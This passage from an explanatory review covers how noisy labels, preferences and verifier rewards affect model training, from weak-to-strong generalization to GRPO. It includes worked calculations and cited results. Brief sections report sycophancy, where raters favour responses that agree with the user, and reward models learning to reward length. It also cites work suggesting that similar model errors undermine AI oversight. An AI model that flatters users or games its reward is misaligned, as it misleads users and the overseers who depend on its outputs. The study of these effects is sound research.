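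Researchers therefore add assumptions. In *Instance-Dependent Label-Noise Learning with Manifold-Regularized Transition Matrix Estimation* (2022), Cheng, Liu and colleagues assume that similar inputs have similar transition matrices, because people tend to make the same mistake on images that look alike. This assumption greatly reduces the number of unknowns, but both explanations of the striped animals satisfy it, so it can't distinguish between them on its own. *Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning under a Structural Causal Model* (2021) lists other assumptions, such as a limit on the noise rate, or errors that depend on separate parts of an image.

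Collecting several labels per input can help. *InstanT* (2023) proves that three independent noisy labels are necessary and sufficient to identify an input's transition matrix, provided the matrix can be inverted. Patterns of agreement can reveal how reliable the raters are. But agreement alone can't distinguish raters who are usually right from raters who are usually wrong in the same way, so someone has to assume which they are.

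Trusted labels provide the missing information directly. In *Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2018) found that a small set of clean labels was enough to correct for severe noise in both images and text, even when the noisy labels would otherwise have made the classifier confidently wrong. In the wildlife project, an expert who checked 100 random photographs would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the mislabelled aardwolves, and would typically find four or five, all side-on. But if side-on aardwolves made up only one photograph in a thousand, a sample of 100 would contain none about 90% of the time.

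### When a weaker model writes the labels

Labels written by another model are a hard case, because a model's errors usually depend on features of the input, and a stronger model may detect the same features. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using a small model in place of a human supervisor to explore how people might supervise models more capable than themselves.

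They first trained the small model on correct labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the student, on those labels, and compared it with a copy that they had fine-tuned on correct ones. Their measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

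If the teacher scores 60%, the student 70% and the copy trained on correct labels 80%, the student has recovered half the gap.

Students generally outperformed their teachers, but the margin varied widely. The tasks included chess puzzles, 22 sets of language questions, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. On the language questions, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap, but the median recovery was about 25% when the smallest teacher, at the GPT-2 end of the range, was paired with the largest student, at the GPT-4 end. On human preferences, students typically recovered about 10% of the gap and rarely more than 20%.

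Burns and colleagues then added a term to the loss that rewards the student for agreeing with its own confident answers:

loss = (1 − α) × cross-entropy with the teacher's label + α × cross-entropy with the student's own answer

Here α sets how much weight the student's answer gets. On the language questions, this term raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between teacher and student. It works when the student can already answer correctly from pretraining and needs the labels mainly to learn what the task is. When the student is confidently wrong, the term reinforces its error.

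Counting votes explains part of this. A small model may misjudge one sentence and get a similar one right, so its errors look inconsistent to a student with a better grasp of the language. But the student copies errors that it can predict. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur made this precise in 2024 in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. For squared errors, and under idealised conditions, they proved that

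student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

The conditions include that the student can represent the right answer and any average of two functions it can represent.

The aardwolf example illustrates the bound. Suppose the teacher gives "aardwolf" a probability of 0.1 for side-on animals and 1 for an equal number of face-on ones. Its average squared error is (0.9² + 0)/2, or 0.405. A student that can't separate the two views gives 0.55 for both, so its error is 0.45², or about 0.20, and its squared disagreement with the teacher is also about 0.20. If the student can separate the views, it can match the teacher exactly, which reduces the disagreement to zero but raises its error to the teacher's 0.405.

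Later results support the idea that a student gains most where its errors differ from its teacher's. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel and colleagues measured how much language models' mistakes overlap and found that students gained more from weaker teachers whose knowledge complemented their own. They also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models grew more capable, which would leave fewer errors for a student to correct. Similarly, the student in the earlier experiment by Fujimura and colleagues corrected most of GPT-4o's scattered mistakes but copied its consistent ones.

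Human supervisors may be harder for a student model to surpass than small-model supervisors are. Burns and colleagues warn that a very capable model could find human errors especially easy to imitate, because its pretraining text is full of human opinions and mistakes. A student that can predict what a rater will believe can fit the rater's labels, including the wrong ones.

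## Conflicting human preferences

Much of the human feedback used to train chatbots consists of preference labels, for which raters compare two responses, and the raters often contradict each other. Some of these contradictions are mistakes, which cancel out much as wrong labels on photographs do. Collecting more labels doesn't remove the contradictions that arise because raters want different things, or because many of them share a taste, such as a liking for long answers.

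### From comparisons to scores

Engineers usually build a reward model by replacing a language model's last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score r. The formula given earlier, the Bradley–Terry model, converts two scores into the probability that a rater will choose A over B, 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Training minimises the cross-entropy loss on the raters' choices, as with image labels, so the predicted probability settles at the share q of votes that went to A.

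Reinforcement learning then makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty of weight β for moving away from the starting model. *Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) gives the best solution to this trade-off, which is to multiply each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score, and then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one.

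Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and fits the language model directly to the comparisons. It uses the same formula, but defines a response's score as β times the logarithm of the factor by which the response's probability has changed since training began. With either method, the best-fitting gap between two scores is the log-odds of the observed preference, ln(q/(1 − q)). *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026) derives this result for DPO.

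### What random flips do

Suppose a share p of raters truly prefers A, and each label flips with probability ε, whatever the responses are. A recorded vote for A is either a true one that survived or a vote for B that flipped, so the observed share is

q = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

As long as ε is below one half, q is above one half exactly when p is, so the preferred response still gets the higher score, but by a smaller margin. If 90% of raters prefer A and ε is 0.2, only 74% of the labels favour A, and the fitted gap between the scores falls from ln 9, or 2.20, to 1.05.

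| True preference for A | Observed with 20% flips | Gap from clean labels | Gap from noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 | 0.62 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Weak preferences keep nearly 60% of their gap, while very strong ones lose most of it. At this flip rate, no response can win more than 80% of the labels on average, so the gap cannot exceed 1.39.

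Narrower gaps weaken the training without changing which option it favours. If the starting model finds A and B equally likely and β is 1, the trained model favours A over B by 90 to 10 with clean labels and by 74 to 26 with noisy ones. Halving β changes the noisy-label result to 89 to 11. Engineers tune β anyway, so they may offset some of the noise without measuring it.

### What noisy preferences cost

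*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the noise rate of typical preference data at 20% to 40%. Crowdworkers' labels in one dataset differed from the reference judgments 19% to 37% of the time, and labels from AI systems were about as noisy.

To measure how much label noise harms training, the researchers needed to know which response was better, so they let a reward model with 11 billion parameters define it. They corrupted its labels at chosen rates, trained a smaller language model on them with DPO, and counted how often the trained model's responses beat those of the same model before preference training. Below a noise rate of 30%, ten more percentage points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, they could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still improved the model at a noise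 rate of 45% but made it worse at 50%.

The counting argument predicts this steepening. The number of labels needed grows as 1/(1 − 2ε)², so going from 20% to 30% noise multiplies it by 2.25, and going from 35% to 45% multiplies it by 9.

Gao and colleagues also compared random flips with two kinds of noise that mostly affect close pairs. At the same noise rate, all three did similar harm, and they concluded that the rate matters more than the type. But none of the three favours one kind of response over another, so the conclusion doesn't extend to biases such as a preference for long answers.

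Newer models show a similar pattern. In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used DPO to train Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dataset of helpful conversations. GPT-5 then compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training. The trained model won 85.4% of comparisons with the original labels, 80.4% after the researchers flipped 20% of the labels, and 69.8% after they flipped 40%. The original labels already contain errors, and if a quarter of them were wrong, the total noise rates would be 25%, 35% and 45%. In that case, the first ten points of added noise lowered the win rate by 5 points and the next ten lowered it by 11.

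A model's tolerance for noise also depends on how easily it separates good responses from bad ones. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, proved that if a model represents the two as tight, well-separated clusters, its error stays near zero until the noise rate ε is close to one half. With N labels, the required gap between ε and one half shrinks roughly as 1/√N, up to a logarithmic factor. If the clusters are looser, the number of labels needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², again up to a logarithmic factor.

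Im and Li checked this by training Llama-3.1-8B on statements that match or contradict a given trait. Accuracy stayed high at higher noise rates for a trait whose two groups of statements lay far apart in the model's last layer (a distance of 18.3) than for one whose groups lay closer together (5.1). A smaller model separated the statements less well and tolerated less noise, so the same noise rate can harm one model but not another.

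### Correcting for flips

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues adapt the loss correction for noisy classifiers to preferences. If L(A, B) is the loss for a vote for A over B, they replace it with

[(1 − ε)L(A, B) − εL(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

This is the earlier two-class correction with equal error rates in both directions, so its average also equals the loss on the true label.

In their test, GPT-2 Large completed film reviews, and a separate classifier scored how positive the results were. With 40% of the preference labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 0.88 after 1,000 steps. The corrected version scored 0.99, as high as DPO with clean labels. The researchers knew the flip rate, ε, because they had added the flips themselves. With real raters the rate is unknown, so engineers have to try several values and use whichever works best on held-out data. The correction also can't restore the information lost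 to flipped labels. By their bound, a flip rate of 40% requires about 25 times as many labels as clean data for the same guarantee.

The label smoothing loss, (1 − ε)L(A, B) + εL(B, A), looks similar to the correction but adds the second term instead of subtracting it. This mixes in the noise a second time. In the worked example, it would lower the 74% preference to 64% and the gap from 1.05 to 0.59. Label smoothing scored 0.83 on the film reviews, below uncorrected DPO. It also lost to ordinary DPO more often than it won in tests by Qu and colleagues, with 20% to 40% of labels flipped. The correction won more often than it lost in those tests.

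Wang and colleagues propose a loss that needs only an upper limit on the noise rate. Much like forward correction for classifiers, it adds the assumed flips to the model's predictions. When an extra 40% of the labels in the Anthropic data were flipped, the loss raised the win rate from 69.8% to 85.6%.

However, the proof that an upper limit on the flip rate is enough assumes that, without noise, everyone would prefer the same response. Suppose 60% of people truly prefer A and the flip rate is 20%, so 56% of the labels favour A. An engineer who assumes a flip rate of 40% would infer a true preference of 80%, because 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.56. If 70% truly preferred A, the same assumption would make the preference look unanimous. Overestimating the flip rate is safe when all disagreement is error, but it understates or erases real differences of opinion.

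### How much disagreement is error

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao et al., 2024) compared the labels in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses with the judgments of eight strong reward models. For about 26% of the labels, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human rater. This does not necessarily mean that 26% of the labels are noise.

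The researchers then had three annotators label 160 of the pairs again and explain their choices. In the cases where the annotators agreed with all eight reward models and disagreed with the original label, 64% of the original labels were plain mistakes. In one, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities, and the original rater chose a response that suggested board games again.

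Only 2% of the disagreements among the annotators came from mistakes. In 94%, either the question was a matter of taste or the annotators had different criteria or thresholds for a good answer. For example, one answer might suggest shopping as a holiday activity and another a visit to the zoo, and which is better depends on the traveller. The sample is small, but it suggests that annotators rarely disagree because of carelessness.

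Some labels record a preference that the rater may not have had. In many of the pairs meant to test harmlessness, the annotators considered both responses bad, but the original raters had to choose one.

### When two groups want different things

Suppose 60% of raters want a short answer, 40% want a long one, and everyone ranks a medium-length answer second. The short answer wins 60% of its comparisons with both the medium and long answers, so it gets the highest score, and 40% of users get the answer they like least.

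Adding a clumsily worded copy of the medium answer, which everyone ranks just below the original, changes the result even though nobody has changed their opinion of the other three answers.

| Response | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Average win rate, without the copy | Average win rate, with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1 | 4 | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
| Clumsy copy | 3 | 3 | – | 33% |
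| Long | 4 | 1 | 40% | 40% |

With the copy included, the medium answer gets the highest score. It is neither group's first choice, and most raters prefer the short one.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as which group the rater belongs to. The paper proves that when hidden context affects the comparisons, the fitted scores rank responses by their average win rate against all the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can give any response any score.

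Training converges when the predicted number of wins for each response matches the observed number, apart from a small adjustment for the penalty on large scores. A response with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the response with the most wins must have the highest score.

The result also shows why random flips are harmless here. If each label is flipped with probability ε < 1/2, a win rate of B becomes ε + (1 − 2ε)B, which keeps the responses in the same order. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a similar result for raters whose judgments vary from moment to moment. Under mild conditions, the scores keep the order of the average ratings if the variation is independent and follows the same distribution for every response.

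The Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. If the 60% in the example claimed to prefer the clumsy copy to the original, the medium answer's average win rate would fall to 47%, and the short answer would come first again.

Comparisons also leave out how much each rater cares. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college in the United States. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose leaving out the grants is worth 1 unit to each of the wealthy 80%, and mentioning them is worth 10 units to each of the others. Mentioning them is worth 2 units per user on average, compared with 0.8 for leaving them out. But 80% of users vote to leave them out, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher.

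Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only comparisons can always recover the average benefit. But giving more weight to intense preferences isn't obviously better, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme views could be dangerous.

The researchers also found hidden context in the Anthropic data. Raters judged some pairs by how helpful the responses were and others by how harmless, but a reward model trained on both sets gets no information about which standard applied. The researchers tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained only on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher for 52% of the prompts, compared with 4% for a model trained only on the harmlessness labels and 25% for one trained on both.

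Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each response. A response that is helpful but harmful gets a wide range because the two kinds of rater disagree about it. Ranking responses by the low end of the range reduced the figure from 25% to 13%, while accuracy in judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%. The method shows engineers where the raters' standards conflict, though it doesn't settle whose standard should take priority.

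### Biases that cancel and biases that don't

A consistent bias doesn't always affect comparisons. If a harsh rater takes two points off every response, the gap between any two scores stays the same. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues note that the shift can differ from prompt to prompt without affecting comparisons, as long as it is the same for all responses to a given prompt.

Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, tested a related kind of error with raters' judgments of how much better one response was than another, on a scale from −3 to 3. They moved every label one level up or down at random, with equal chance except at the ends of the scale. Their reward model scored 84.6% on a standard test, compared with 84.3% for the original labels. Replacing half the labels with random ones lowered the score to 75.7%. (With three-quarters of the labels moved by one level,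 it scored 80.8%, so differences of a few points may be chance.)

The researchers call moving labels by one level a "systematic shift", but the direction varies from label to label, so the errors largely average out. A one-level move also can't reverse a preference between two responses. The experiment therefore doesn't show what would happen if every label moved in the same direction. That would favour whichever response came first in the pair, a bias engineers can counter by randomising the order.

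A bias towards a feature of the response is more harmful. Suppose raters unconsciously add 1 to the score of the longer answer. If the shorter answer is better by 0.5, 62% of unbiased raters would choose it, but only 38% of these raters do. The effect is the same as flipping every label for that pair, so corrections that assume a flip rate below one half can't undo it, and more labels only reinforce the error. If the shorter answer is better by 2.2, it still wins 77% of the votes, so the bias reverses the majority only in closer pairs. The overall noise rate can therefore look low while the reward model learns to reward length itself.

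Agreement with the user is another such feature. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that raters in existing preference data were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's views. People also sometimes preferred a convincingly written response that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward based on length alone could reproduce most of the improvement that models gained from this kind of training.

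Noise that depends on features is not always a bias in this sense. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) used comparisons of short clips to train simulated robots to walk and run. They flipped 10% to 40% of the labels in several ways, such as flipping mostly when the clips looked alike or mostly when the forces at the robot's joints differed greatly. A flip rate that varies between pairs doesn't change the majority's choice in any pair, as long as the rate stays below one half for every pair.

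Even so, RIME, a leading method for filtering out wrong preference labels, failed on some of these patterns, and methods with no filter did better in most of the settings. RIME's designers built it for uniform noise. Such filters usually treat labels as probably wrong when they differ sharply from the reward model's predictions, so if the model has learned the pattern of errors, the filter may discard correct labels instead. But the simulated walker did better when the flips depended on joint forces than with uniform noise.

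Qu and colleagues' method has a similar weakness. It learns how much weight to give each label by checking whether the model's preferences stay the same after a program translates the prompt into Chinese and back. When 20% of the labels in a summarisation task were flipped at random, it gave correct labels an average weight of 0.72 and flipped ones 0.33. But a model that had learned to favour long answers would probably still favour them after the translation, and so pass the check.

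If engineers suspect that a feature such as length is biasing the ratings, they can ask raters to compare answers of equal length, or estimate the effect of length separately and leave it out of the reward. They still have to decide how much of the preference for long answers is a mistake, because some users want the detail.

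## Random errors in the rewards of reinforcement learning

The labels in the earlier sections existed before training began. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes responses during training and a verifier grades them. DeepSeek popularised the method with its R1 model, and most open reasoning models now rely on it, according to Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), repeats four steps:

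1. The model writes several responses to the same question, for example eight.
2. The verifier gives each response a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the response's advantage.
4. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely.

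If a perfect verifier accepts two of eight responses, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct response then has an advantage of 1.73, and each wrong response has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

A long response almost never recurs word for word, so random errors, like the fresh label flips described earlier, fall on new responses each time and leave the model no fixed wrong label to memorise. But a label influences training only if the model can generate responses that match it, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* If the model never solves a problem, even a perfect verifier has no correct response to reward.

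### How J sets the direction of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how random errors change the average update. Let s be the share of the model's responses to a question that are correct. Let TPR be the verifier's true-positive rate and FPR its false-positive rate, so that Youden's index J is TPR − FPR. The average reward is

q = FPR + J × s

Each reward is 0 or 1, so its standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). In a large group, the average advantage is (TPR − q)/σ for a correct response and (FPR − q)/σ for a wrong one. Subtracting the second from the first removes q:

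advantage gap = (TPR − FPR)/σ = J/σ

In the simplest version of the theory, with one kind of correct response and one kind of wrong one, s changes at a rate proportional to

λ × (J/σ) × [s(1 − s)]²

where λ is the learning rate. If J is above zero, s rises towards 1. If J is zero, the average update vanishes and the model drifts at random. If J is negative, s falls towards 0. When the verifier flips correct and wrong verdicts equally often, at a rate ε, J equals 1 − 2ε, the same factor as for flipped labels and preferences.

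Take a verifier that accepts 70% of correct responses and 20% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.5.

| Correct responses | Average reward | Advantage gap with this verifier | Advantage gap with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.25 | 1.15 | 3.33 |
| 50% | 0.45 | 1.01 | 2.00 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 1.05 | 3.33 |
| 99% | 0.695 | 1.09 | 10.05 |

Rad and colleagues estimate that training at a J of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. That is about right while the model solves around half the problems, but by their equation the delay is longer when it solves very few or nearly all of them. Going from 10% to 90% correct takes about 2.4 times as many steps, and going from 90% to 99% takes about six times as many. These figures assume large groups. With groups of eight, the delay near 99% is shorter, because all the responses are correct in more than nine groups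 in ten, and the model would learn nothing from those groups even with a perfect verifier.

A J of 0.5 is realistic. Gupta and Joshi report error rates measured on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. A language model used as the verifier had a J of about 0.50, though its errors may not have been random.

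To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs, and flipped the verifier's verdicts at chosen rates. They trained on 10,239 problems for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight, and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
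|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory, but the speed in the last row does not. With J at −0.1, the model should have unlearned at less than a tenth of the speed at which it learns from a perfect verifier, yet it lost almost everything. Rad and colleagues suggest that a worsening model may write more responses that exceed the length limit. The training software gives those responses a reward of zero even when they are on the right track, which would lower J further.

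The two rows with a J of 0.3 show that J is not the whole story. At the model's starting accuracy, the advantage gap is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. In the first case rewards are rare and all of them go to correct responses, while in the second most wrong responses earn a reward too. (Groups of eight narrow the difference, because false negatives then leave about three-quarters of the groups with no reward at all.)

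By the same formula, false negatives do more harm than false positives once a model is right more than half the time. That may be why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) found false negatives more damaging. It trained small Qwen models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems that are much easier for such models than Rad's programming tasks.

### Does noise only slow learning down?

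Rad and colleagues sum up their theory as "rate, not fate", meaning that random errors slow learning but don't change where it ends, as long as J is above zero. Their runs were too short to confirm this. At a J of 0.7, the model had gained 5.8 points when training stopped, compared with 8.0 with a perfect verifier, and its accuracy was still rising.

The best-known evidence of tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, with four responses per problem, and flipped all four rewards on randomly chosen problems. With 40% of problems flipped, J is 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% for clean rewards. With 50% flipped, J is zero and training failed.

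The model reached that peak within about 150 steps. If J alone determined the speed of learning, the model should have needed roughly five times as many steps as with clean rewards, so much of the gain probably didn't depend on the rewards being right. Lv and colleagues suspect the same, arguing that a response with a wrong final answer can still contain useful reasoning, which the model already learned in pretraining. When they ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First I need to", accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space.

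Completely random rewards can also appear to work. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards raised the MATH-500 accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gains largely vanished on a newer exam, and models from the Llama and OLMo2 families improved little or got worse. One explanation is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B completed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but results from Qwen models on MATH-500 are weak evidence that random errors cancel out.

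Llama-3.1-8B also did much worse in Lv's experiment. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 0 when the rewards for 30% of questions were flipped, even though J was 0.4, a level at which the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning.

The training algorithm may have contributed. Lv and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of with the group's average, as GRPO does. If a weak model gets all four answers wrong and the verifier flips the rewards, PPO reinforces all four answers, whereas GRPO would ignore the rewards because they are equal. A model that fails most questions would often have wrong answers reinforced this way. Fewer than half of the updates on its wrong answers would reinforce them, but these could still overwhelm a model that rarely produces a correct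 response.

### Why the measured losses differ so much

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, found losses of 0.2 to 30.7 percentage points when they flipped the rewards of individual responses. The table gives some of their results on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. The last column is for a correction described below.

| Model and task | False-positive, false-negative rate | J | Clean rewards | Noisy rewards | Noisy rewards, corrected |
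|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 74.3% | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 74.3% | 48.4% | 56.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 10%, 20% | 0.7 | 65.7% | 59.8% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 40%, 50% | 0.1 | 65.7% | 35.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.8% | 52.6% | 53.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 30%, 40% | 0.3 | 52.2% | 24.9% | 31.6% |

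These runs lasted a fixed number of epochs, so a model that learned more slowly had no extra time to catch up. They also included a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Rad's and Lv's experiments did not. With such a penalty, a model that would otherwise only learn more slowly can end up permanently worse.

With a penalty of weight β and plain rewards (without GRPO's division by σ), the best solution multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the response's average reward, as in preference training. Average reward differs by J between correct and wrong responses, so the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of e^(J/β). If β is 0.5, a model that starts at 50% correct ends at 88% with a perfect verifier and at 73% with a J of 0.5, however long it trains. If β is 0.1, it ends above 99% in both cases, so the verifier's errors barely lower final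 accuracy when the penalty is weak.

El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for GRPO. With a fixed penalty and a J between 0 and 1, the final accuracy is always lower than with clean rewards, but still higher than the starting model's. Rad and colleagues also find that a penalty makes the end point depend on J. The two theories are therefore consistent, and "rate, not fate" applies only to training without a penalty.

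Another difference is clipping, which most training runs use to limit how far one round of updates can change the probability of a response, so that a single false reward does less damage. El Mansouri's main experiments left clipping out. Gupta and Joshi report that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noisy rewards by about six points. El Mansouri and colleagues conclude that clipping stabilises training but does not correct the bias from false positives and false negatives. In Rad's theory, clipping makes almost no difference as long as the steps are small.

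None of this explains why Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4 on the same task, with the same error rates and almost the same clean accuracy. Lv and colleagues found the opposite, with a Qwen model tolerating errors better than a Llama model, so model family doesn't reliably predict tolerance either. Repeating these runs several times would show how much of the difference is due to chance.

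*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tested whether more computing power can make up for noise by increasing the number of responses per question. The gain from each increase shrank quickly, and noisy training stayed behind clean training. This counts against treating extra responses as a substitute for a better verifier, but it doesn't settle whether longer training would close the gap. A larger group of responses reduces the random variation around the average update, but Rad's formula for the average update doesn't include group size.

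### Flipping one response or the whole group

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) compared errors affecting individual responses with errors affecting a whole group at once. They trained two open models, Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B, on 374 short Python problems, each with three unit tests. The reward was the share of tests that a program passed, and the errors changed each time a problem was repeated.

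Whole-group flips did little harm at rates up to 30%. Late in training, Qwen3 8B scored within one point of its clean result of 89.0% at the tested rates up to 20%, and about two points below it at 30%. Its score dropped substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are rough because the validation set has only 90 problems. At a rate of 20%, the 95% interval for the change in score runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

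Flips at the level of individual responses or individual test results were more harmful. At a rate of 10%, they lowered the models' best scores by 3.0 to 4.6 points, although each figure comes from one or two runs.

The reason is in the third step of GRPO. Flipping a whole group replaces each reward r with 1 − r, which leaves the standard deviation σ unchanged and reverses the sign of every advantage. Flipping a share ε of groups therefore multiplies the average advantage by 1 − 2ε. Flipping the same share of individual responses gives the same J but also increases σ. For a question that the model solves one time in eight, the clean advantage gap is 3.02. Flipping 10% of groups reduces it to 2.42, while flipping 10% of responses raises σ from 0.33 to 0.40 and reduces the gap to 2.00.

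Individual flips can also produce an update where there should be none. If all eight responses are correct, flipping every reward leaves the rewards equal, so GRPO gives each response an advantage of zero. If the verifier wrongly rejects just one, that response gets an advantage of −2.65. At a flip rate of 10%, at least one of the eight rewards flips in 57% of such groups. The resulting updates are random and cancel on average, but they make up a growing part of training as the model learns to solve more of its problems.

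Lv and colleagues flipped whole questions because they expected this to do more damage than flipping individual responses, which they thought would only slow learning. But individual flips seem to do more damage, at least with GRPO, which probably explains part of the gap between Lv's small losses and El Mansouri's large ones.

Real verifiers appear to fall between these two cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a rule-based checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, though some of that correlation may reflect how hard the question is.

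Plesner's results also suggest that noise may delay learning without destroying the model's abilities. With 40% of groups flipped, Qwen3 8B solved 75.6% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 81.4% after clean training. Given sixteen attempts per problem, it did as well as the cleanly trained model. It could still find the correct programs but had not learned to favour them as strongly.

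### Correcting for known error rates

Engineers who know the verifier's error rates can adjust the rewards so that the errors average out, much as Natarajan and colleagues did for class-dependent label noise. El Mansouri and colleagues use

corrected reward = (reward − FPR)/J

For the verifier with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.6 and a rejected one gets −0.4. A correct response then averages 0.7 × 1.6 − 0.3 × 0.4 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.2 × 1.6 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0, as with a perfect verifier.

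This correction alone has no effect in GRPO, because subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages whether the two rewards are 0 and 1 or −0.4 and 1.6. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore either use Dr. GRPO, a variant that skips the division, or divide by an estimate of the clean standard deviation. They get this estimate by subtracting the variance that the errors added from the variance of the corrected rewards. For a model that is right half the time, this gives 0.99 − 0.74 = 0.25, the variance of clean rewards.

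The correction improved every noisy result in the table above, but it usually recovered only part of the loss. This is expected in Dr. GRPO because, with a single pair of error rates for all questions, the correction multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which has the same effect as raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty by that factor. The random part of each update grows as much as the useful part. Engineers could therefore get much of the benefit by tuning the learning rate and the penalty, without knowing the error rates.

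With real reward models, the error rates are unknown. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them by setting aside a fifth of the training problems, altering the numbers in half of the correct solutions, and counting the reward model's mistakes on the altered and unaltered solutions. One reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2% of wrong solutions but rejected 39% of correct ones. Correcting for these errors raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2%, the largest gain in these tests. But altered solutions may be easier to spot than a model's own mistakes, which would make the estimated false-positive rate too low.

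Some of the smaller gains could be chance. In one comparison, GRPO scored 76.5% without correction and 72.8% with the corrected rewards but the ordinary standard deviation. This difference more likely reflects variation between runs than an effect of the correction, because El Mansouri and colleagues' own argument implies that the two versions compute the same advantages. They interpret the lower score as evidence that a partial correction does harm. Several of the reported improvements are smaller than this difference of 3.7 points.

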